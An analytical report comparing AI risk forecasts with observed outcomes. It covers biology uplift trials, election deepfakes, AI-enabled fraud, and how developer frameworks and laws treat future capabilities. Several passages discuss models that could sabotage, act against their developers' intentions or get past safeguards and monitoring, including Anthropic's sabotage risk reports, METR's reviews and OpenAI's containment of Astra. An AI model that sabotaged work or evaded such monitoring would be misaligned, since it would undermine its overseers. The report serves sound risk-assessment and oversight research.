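The two trials are hard to compare because RAND's teams had to deal with refusals, whereas Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards, and the graders used different scales. Some of the apparent progress may have come from better elicitation. But Anthropic's own trials also suggest progress, since its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53 under the updated grading scheme.

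### From written answers to laboratory work

Two larger trials, both published in February 2026, tested models from around mid-2025. One used written and computer tasks, and the other used a real laboratory.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had also answered four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three.

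The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Some participants evidently failed to get the models' best answers, or overruled the models when they were right. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed, despite the safeguards.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the laboratory trial for Active Site, a non-profit, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete harmless tasks similar to those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received the materials but almost no instructions. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block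 dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). With so few successes, the AI group's true chance of finishing could have been anywhere from a quarter of the other group's to 2.6 times as high.

The researchers designed the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The work was much harder than they expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

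Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but the steps are not independent evidence, because people who reached a late step had also completed the earlier ones. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

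| Trial | Models tested | Participants | Task | With AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Summer 2023 | 12 teams of three | Attack plan | 3.30 against 3.52 out of 9, not significant |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, mid-2023 version | 100 | Written tasks | Experts +0.88 and students +0.25 out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Acquisition plan | 63% against 25% |
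| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly mid-2025 | 57 | Written and computer tasks | Over 17% against about 5% |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 153 | Laboratory work | 5.2% against 6.6%, not significant |

The studies in the last two rows used several of the same models, so weaker AI in the laboratory probably doesn't explain the difference between their results. Written tests use precise questions from experts, but a novice at a bench may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and the AI group requested the right ones no more often than the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from a description.

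The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph was an obvious way to ask whether cells looked healthy. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots might not have helped much.

New models are still tested mostly with written questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, includes VCT results for only the 107 of 279 questions that need no images. It says that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. A higher score on such a test would be very weak evidence about whether the 2025 laboratory result still holds.

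### What forecasters expected

In a 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

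Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it had already happened by April 2025, within months of the survey. A government that relied on the experts would have made almost the same planning mistake as one that assumed no change, since neither would have expected such a model within three years. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated test scores, though by fewer years.

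Forecasts of the laboratory trial erred in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 people made forecasts before the results were known.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
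| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Someone who accepted the overall forecast of 12% for the internet-only group and assumed that AI would add nothing would have overestimated the AI group's result by 7 percentage points. The median forecaster overestimated it by 22 points. This is one of the few cases in which a forecast of no effect was clearly more accurate than the experts' forecasts, and it concerned the kind of evidence closest to a real attack.

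After seeing the results, the forecasters expected little to change soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if somebody repeated the trial with 2026 models and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since one trial with nine successes in total is weak evidence about a trend.

Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI said it expected some successors of o3 to reach its high-risk level for biology. OpenAI later put its ChatGPT Agent product in that category, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. But OpenAI made both the forecast and the classification itself, and the classification reflected a risk that the product could meaningfully help novices, not a finding that it had.

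The estimates of epidemic risk are even harder to judge than the forecasts of ability. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on a written test, but at only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The second condition is surely more alarming, so the experts were probably not estimating such small probabilities consistently. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters after o3 had passed the written test, and the median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, the same figure the earlier experts gave for the case where no model had passed it. The two panels had different members and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, but the later panel did not treat the test result as a reason to raise the risk fivefold.

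The experts thought defences would greatly reduce the risk. In the influenza scenario, their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders.

### The case for anchoring

The case for anchoring risk assessments to demonstrated capabilities is stronger in biology than in hacking. Forecasting harm from a trend in test scores requires further assumptions about whether novices can use the answers, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result effectively. Researchers have tested the first assumption and part of the third. Experts who extrapolated from the information models could provide were badly wrong about the laboratory work.

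The other obstacles to a biological attack are not changing as fast as AI capabilities. MITRE (2024), an American research organisation, expected a lack of practical skill, materials and equipment to hold back most people who might try to use AI for biotechnology. The historical record fits this view. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36, or about one in 5,800, were biological. The median death toll of those 36 was zero. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use a biological toxin and failed because its members did not understand the bacterium that produced it. OpenAI's researchers found that dangerous instructions were already easy to get online in 2024, yet attacks remained rare. If a lack of information was not what stopped most would-be attackers, better information might not lead to many more attacks.

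Assessors also have no way to discover that an alarming biological forecast was wrong. Suppose one assessor puts the annual risk of a major epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The chance of two years without an epidemic is 99.4% on the first estimate and 97% on the second, so two such years would give almost no reason to prefer the first. A hacking forecast that is too high will soon look wrong, but a biological one could be used to justify expensive restrictions indefinitely. On this argument, assessors should report what trials have shown and not put numbers on the rest.

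This is a strong argument against precise forecasts of attacks but a weaker one for assuming that AI's help will stay at its 2025 level, because the same two quiet years would give no reason to trust that assumption either. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting for an attack before deciding which safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has a commercial interest in being trusted with such models, but the reasoning is sound, since a single successful attack could kill very many people.

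Practical skill may also be a smaller obstacle than it appears. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to make a bomb, and they report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. Accurate guidance is not enough, as the laboratory trial showed, and one bomb-maker is weak evidence about biology. But some laboratory results support their view. More than half of the internet-only novices learned to grow human cells, a task that experts had expected to require a teacher. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot, which tested eight people on basic procedures, AI gave no measurable help, but everyone did surprisingly well.

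Trained biologists could also be attackers, and they already have many of the practical skills that the novices lacked. OpenAI's 2024 trial found a larger gain for experts than for students. No laboratory trial of similar size has tested trained biologists, so relying on the novices' result would leave out the group that better information might help most.

The laboratory result could quickly become outdated if AI starts doing the work instead of giving advice. That happened in hacking, where chatbots gave novices no clear help in August 2025, but by April 2026 a product that could operate a computer had solved the same challenges. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work, and that automated laboratories may eventually take over some of the physical work. Until then, someone still has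 to handle the cells, which is a reason to expect slower change than in hacking over the next year or two.

An assessor can reasonably project continued progress on written and computer tasks while starting the estimate for laboratory work close to the 2025 result, with a range that allows for AI giving much more help. New laboratory trials should change that estimate more than new test scores, but trials are slow. The novices finished on 22 August 2025 and Hong and colleagues' paper is dated 18 February 2026, so the newest models in the trial were six months old when the results came out.

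## Influence campaigns and fraud: warnings compared with observed use

Biosecurity experts still disagree about how much AI helps a novice in the laboratory, but few people now doubt that it can write a plausible news story or copy a voice. AI systems demonstrated those abilities years ago, so forecasters have mostly argued about who would use them and how much damage would follow. Warnings about elections overstated AI's effects, at least the measurable ones. Fraud involving AI, however, has cost Americans hundreds of millions of dollars in a single year.

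### The model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a coherent page of text. It was unreliable by later standards. It sometimes described fires burning under water, and only about half of its samples were reasonable even on familiar topics such as Brexit. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four misuses the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. Because of these concerns, OpenAI published only a much smaller version.

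In May OpenAI switched to releasing larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this gave it time to study the risks between releases, with help from outside partners. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, barely more than the next largest version's 6.72. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extra training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

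Although the harmful ability existed, at least in a laboratory, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse when the full model came out that November. The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It admitted it could not be aware of every threat.

Holding GPT-2 back is unlikely to be the reason. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several outsiders copied the model in whole or in part during 2019, and anyone could download the original from November of that year.

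Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the episode five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that all the misuses on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. A three-year assessment written in February 2019 would have expired nine months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the forecast was wrong for a near-term assessment even though it named the right misuses.

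Clark thinks part of the mistake was imagining what an evil OpenAI would do with the model. Few attackers are that skilled, and misuse spread only once simple interfaces made the technology easy to use. Similarly, AI-assisted hacking rose after a convenient free tool appeared. Clark also failed to foresee that people would generate low-grade text to make money online, which he considered probably the most disruptive use by 2024.

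The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares OpenAI's decision to restrict GPT-2 with Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Anthropic could point to thousands of serious software flaws that its model had found, while OpenAI had passable text and a list of possible misuses. Clark himself makes a similar criticism. He says OpenAI had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had no experiment to support other warnings, such as the one about impersonation.

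### Counting deepfakes in 2024

By 2024 AI was far more capable, and countries with nearly half the world's population were holding elections. In January the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of research on AI and elections, cites a prediction of "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information. These statements are hard to compare with what happened, because they don't specify how many fakes would circulate or how many votes would change.

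That same month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording told reporters it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The calls demonstrated the capability ten months before the presidential election, yet nobody repeated them on that scale. The consultant who ordered them faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. PolitiFact also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who said AI did not drive the spread of two of the major falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

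Britain's Alan Turing Institute followed the year's elections most systematically. An early report, covered by TechInformed, found signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. The institute then monitored the British, French and European Parliament campaigns through June and July. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports only 16 confirmed viral cases of such content, and the institute found no meaningful effect on the results. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections?* reports that the institute found far more viral AI disinformation in the American campaign, but still a "relatively moderate" amount.

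A count of confirmed viral cases misses fakes that spread in private messages and those nobody recognised. The institute's lead author, Sam Stockwell, asked for better access to platform data for this kind of research, according to UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024).

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan classified every case in *WIRED*'s database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate who had lost his voice, for instance, openly used a cloned one to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making the same content without AI, using actors or video editors, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count by the News Literacy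 Project, which found that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-made content in misinformation about the American election.

Their sample has the same weakness as the Turing Institute's, since it contains only cases that journalists noticed. A low cost per item is also weak evidence about a campaign that needs thousands of different items, where AI would save much more. But the finding explains why one good fake video was never much of an advantage.

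Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, a paper for the Munich Security Conference, likewise judged AI disinformation less common and less effective than widely expected. However, Microsoft identified a China-based operation around Taiwan's January election as its first confirmed case of a state using AI-made material to try to influence a foreign vote.

None of this rules out small effects. Suppose researchers showed a fake to one random group of voters in a close two-way race and not to another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a percentage point at the usual significance level, they would need about 157,000 people in each group. Half a point can decide an election, so finding no evidence that AI changed the result does not show that the result would have been the same without it. The large effects described in the warnings would have been easier to detect.

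### The elections of 2025 and 2026

In *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, gave a 10–30% chance that disinformation or any AI-enabled cyber activity would fundamentally undermine the next general election. Under that forecast, the election would probably not be fundamentally undermined, so that outcome would be little evidence that the forecast was wrong.

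Data for 2025 are thinner than for 2024. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* says that comprehensive figures are unavailable because news coverage declined. For the same reason, a fall in reported cases would be weak evidence that use had fallen. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) reports that researchers found relatively little AI content in the October 2025 Dutch election, but that some deepfake posts drew 23 times as much engagement as standard political content. Those were the most successful posts, and the engagement may have included people who found them funny or didn't believe them.

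The American midterms of November 2026 are a better test because use grew so much. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). A 2024 forecast that assumed constant spending would have been about $60,000.

The effect on election results was much less impressive. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas (Javaid 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). The Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, but a forecast of no change did well for AI's visible effect on results in 2026, though it failed completely for AI's use.

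Some experts interviewed for CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) think the damage was to trust and social cohesion. Others had warned before the vote that people would start to doubt real recordings. Such harm is plausible, but it needs to be measured separately. Otherwise, a failed prediction about votes can turn into a prediction about trust that nobody can check.

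Foreign operations also continued. In October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Legitimate outlets published some of this work. OpenAI had put "misleading news articles" first on its list of misuses in 2019, more than seven years earlier.

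### Fraud and sexual images

For 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall. Scammers use AI to clone voices and to make fake profiles, identity documents and videos of celebrities or relatives, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

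The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, twice the figure for other complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes a scam twice as profitable, because AI-related losses came disproportionately from investment scams, which tend to be expensive with or without AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. That is 71% of them, compared with 41% of losses overall.

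The FBI says its AI figures may be too low, and victims who never realise that a voice was synthetic won't mention AI. Some of the figures could also be too high, if some victims mentioned AI only because a fraudster had offered them shares in a fake AI company.

Total losses rose by 26%, or roughly $4.3 billion, in 2025. Even if every dollar of AI-related loss was new that year and would not have happened without AI, AI would explain only about a fifth of the increase. AI-related losses are large, but their growth rate is unknown because there is only one year of data.

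Kapoor and Narayanan list nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material among the real dangers of AI. Clark observed that abuse of synthetic imagery rose after simple tools such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator, became available. Neither gives figures, so this is weaker evidence about the size of the problem than complaints to the FBI are about fraud.

### When a new ability leads to more harm

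A harmful act requires several inputs, and making one easier to obtain matters most when a shortage of it was holding people back. Content for political misinformation was already plentiful, but attention and trust were scarce. *Don't Panic Yet* cites 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

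Cutting the cost of fakes can help a fraudster much more than a propagandist. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a convincing fake from $300 to $1. A propagandist who must also spend $10,000 to get people to watch it saves about 3%. A fraudster who uses a fake to imitate a victim's daughter on the phone has, say, a 2% chance of getting $10,000, so each call brings in $200 on average. He would lose an average of $100 per call if the fake cost $300, but make $199 if it cost $1, and he could then try it on thousands of families.

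| | Election deepfakes | Fraud | Sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was convincing content scarce? | Rarely | Yes, where each victim needs a tailored deception | Yes, for people who can't edit pictures |
| Were there cheap substitutes? | Yes, such as misleadingly cut videos | Yes, for many scams | Photo editing, which takes skill |
| How does the attacker benefit? | Only if enough people change their votes | Directly, from a single victim | Directly, from having or sharing the image |
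| Can anyone measure the harm? | Barely | Partly, through complaints | Partly, if victims report it |

The fraud column is mixed because more than 95% of reported losses had no known link to AI. Most swindlers evidently manage without it.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) explains the scarcity of deceptive deepfakes differently. It finds that political consultants and influencers make their use of AI obvious, or use it for promotion, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. This explanation fits the penalties for the New Hampshire calls. It also fits fraud, since an anonymous swindler has no reputation to protect. It is compatible with the earlier explanation, and an assessor should probably consider both.

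Kapoor and Narayanan predicted before the 2024 elections that distribution would limit AI misinformation, so this explanation predates the results. But the limiting factor can change. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* describes experiments around American, Canadian and Polish elections in which a short conversation with a chatbot shifted voters' preferences more than professional campaign videos did. Outside an experiment, a campaign has to get voters to start that conversation, which is currently expensive. In one survey of eight countries, only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. If that share grew a lot, whoever influenced the chatbots' answers would already have an audience, and the record from 2024 and 2026 would be a poor guide to the risk.

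Limiting assessments to demonstrated capabilities would not have prevented the overestimates about elections. Cloned voices had been used in a real campaign by the end of January 2024, so an assessor following the rule could still have predicted chaos in November. Counting only measured harm would have avoided that mistake, but it would also have excluded AI-related fraud until the FBI published its first figures in April 2026. The assessor needed separate forecasts of how many people would use the capability and what they would gain from it.

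## What safety frameworks and laws ask assessors to consider

None of the main AI safety frameworks and laws limits assessors to capabilities that a model has already demonstrated. Most start from tests of existing models and add an allowance for what the testers missed, or for progress before the next round of tests. Some also require a forecast, but only the EU's code of practice requires the forecast to include dates.

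Leading developers have written their own policies on catastrophic risk: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. Developers can also sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. NIST's guidance on managing misuse risk, whose second draft came out in January 2025, is voluntary too. California's SB 53 has been binding since January 2026.

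| Text | Operative words | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Doubled progress that "we observe or expect" | Forecast for automated AI research, mostly existing models elsewhere |
| OpenAI | Models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" the top level | Forecast, without a required date or probability |
| Google | An alert when a danger level "may be reached" before the next assessment | Demonstrated plus buffer |
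| EU Code | When developers "reasonably foresee" exceeding their highest level so far | Explicit forecast |
| SB 53 | Capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" | Left to the developer |
| NIST draft | "Anticipate potential misuse risk" | Forecast, voluntary |

The developers' policies mostly govern what to do with existing models that the developer can test. A national agency looking two years ahead also has to consider models nobody has built yet. Even a company policy based entirely on testing would therefore be a poor precedent for leaving forecasts out of a national assessment.

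### How long a buffer lasts

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a sixfold buffer below the danger level, measured in effective compute. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic was supposed to repeat its tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold. If everything worked, effective compute could grow fourfold after a model passed and still be below the danger level by a factor of 1.5, which left room for errors.

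How long the sixfold buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. The current policy gives an example in which it grows ninefold a year, with a factor of three from more computing and another factor of three from better methods. At that rate the buffer lasts just under ten months. If progress were twice as fast, as in Anthropic's definition of a dramatic acceleration, it would last less than five months.

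Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions about one. The new rule instead called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results, so assessments were still meant to account for future capabilities.

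Google links its buffer to its testing schedule. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could increase the risk of severe harm, and runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to them. It sets alert thresholds intended to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or adjust the alerts if progress is fast enough to make the buffer too small.

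This is a good design, but the framework gives no figure for the buffer or the expected rate of progress. If a model sets off an alert and Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, Google may also move the alert. That will sometimes be the right correction, but without the figures, outsiders can't tell whether Google is correcting the alert or loosening the rule because it was inconvenient.

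OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model. It also promises to start work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, even before making a formal finding, which leaves more time to build them.

Anthropic's current policy is closer to a demonstrated-only rule in one respect. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models and practices as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. But the policy's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on expectations. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if it observed or expected progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because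 of automation, such that the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was constant or slowing. Its reasoning was that if such helpful tools had not made overall progress any faster, that could be a good reason to predict no acceleration later either. Anthropic therefore has to extrapolate progress even to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

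### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Test results often don't clearly show whether a model is dangerous or safe. Whether a developer adds safeguards in these cases depends on the burden of proof. The developer could add them only if tests show that the model is dangerous, or add them unless tests show that it is safe.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had to assess whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a release with ordinary safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from that capability threshold, and required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, if the model was beyond it.

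Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and the model's score in the weapon-planning trial was just under the maximum that Anthropic considered acceptable. But Anthropic had clearly ruled out the danger for every earlier model and could not do so for Opus 4. It therefore released Opus 4 on 22 May with the ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters against dangerous requests and tighter protection against theft of the model. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day with ordinary safeguards.

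A rule limited to demonstrated capabilities would have let Anthropic release Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards. The rule Anthropic used required it only to acknowledge that the tests of Opus 4 weren't good enough to show that the model was safe, not to forecast the next model's ability.

Forecasting still mattered because Anthropic needed to have the safeguards ready by the release. It had published an outline of its ASL-3 plans seven months earlier, in October 2024, when its models still needed only the ordinary safeguards. If it had waited for an ambiguous test result before starting work, it would have had to delay the release or go ahead without the stricter safeguards.

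Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also made the stricter set easier to meet by excluding attacks by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the main biological danger came from many people getting around a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a trick that works on the public version than through a stolen copy. That argument is reasonable, but the timing shows why it matters who can change the rules, since the value of a precautionary classification depends on the safeguards it triggers.

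In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Despite this conclusion, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk, because it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5 to write one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

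### OpenAI's classification of Astra

OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking in August 2026, while it was still developing the model. Under its framework, a model is "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

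On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming Astra model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

OpenAI responded by isolating its testing environments, restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, and monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider slowdown, including a two-week pause in some training, but the company attributed the slowdown partly to a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much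 computing power as the activity it monitored.

The 2025 framework was in one way stricter than what OpenAI did. For a Critical model, it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead introduced new controls, continued the work that met them and paused the rest. This may have been consistent with the rule, since OpenAI had only failed to rule out the Critical level, but it was not exactly the response required for a model that had reached that level.

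By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* states that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections. If OpenAI had waited for a positive finding, it would have spent more than three weeks running a Critical model under rules meant for a weaker one.

Astra is a better test of precaution than Opus 4 because OpenAI got a firmer answer within weeks about whether its precautionary classification was correct. But one confirmed case can't show how often such classifications are false alarms. OpenAI also assessed its own classification, and the result depends on which defences a target needs to count as "hardened".

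OpenAI said in August that it needed to go beyond the current framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage, from containing models during research to preventing misuse after release. Applying safeguards during research means assessing a model's risks well before the developer knows what the finished version can do.

### Why a finding of low risk expires

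Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covered the period up to 15 July, assessed the risk that the company's own models might act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low. METR published its review of that rating on 20 October. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to training meant to make the models behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

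A hypothetical calculation shows why the reason matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of serious sabotage, to attempt it and to get past the safeguards, and the chances of these are 1%, 10% and 50%. The combined chance is 0.05%. If a later model is much more capable and the first figure rises to 80%, the combined chance becomes 4%, which is 80 times as high, even though the model is no more inclined to sabotage and the safeguards are no worse.

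Evidence that a model can't do something provides no information about what it would do if it could. Once the model can do it, an assessor needs good evidence about the other two figures, and METR thought that evidence was weak. Under Anthropic's policy, the argument for safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", but as the risk becomes harder to rule out, it will probably need evidence from monitoring, restrictions and the model's own behaviour.

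The claims in METR's earlier reviews had explicit limits. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) assessed a claim that covered Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and future models within a stated scope. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a claim about automated research that applied to Opus 4.6 or less capable Anthropic models. Limits like these are more useful than an expiry date alone, because a finding can become obsolete in a week or stay valid for a year, depending on which new models are released.

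The October review came out 97 days after the period it covered, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. If the abilities needed for sabotage were growing as fast as AISI's February estimate for hacking, they would have increased by about 60% in that time. The delay is long enough to matter, although nobody has shown that these abilities grow at that rate.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Less than 16 months later, it had to abandon that argument for hacking because it could not rule out the highest danger level. A two-year assessment that relied on those limitations in April 2025 would still have had eight months to run.

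### What the EU, California and NIST require

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This helps explain why the legal texts also use capability levels and safeguards. The EU Code has the strictest requirements for forecasts.

A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must define levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must estimate when it expects to have a model above the highest level any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The developer may use surveys and forecasts produced with other companies.

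The Code also requires a safety margin. When choosing it, developers must consider improvements after the assessment, the possibility that testers failed to draw out a model's full ability, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. An assessor who had consistently underestimated hacking scores would have a reason to widen the margin next time. Under the AI Act, the European Commission was scheduled to gain enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly it will judge these estimates.

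SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A risk can be foreseeable before it has caused any harm, so the law does not restrict developers to considering past attacks. But it doesn't require them to estimate the date or probability of future abilities, and a developer could probably comply by testing only the models it has.

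California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a voluntary promise to forecast can become a legal duty. OpenAI's framework under that law is its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which is also a public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The passage about models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, so it may not have the same legal force.

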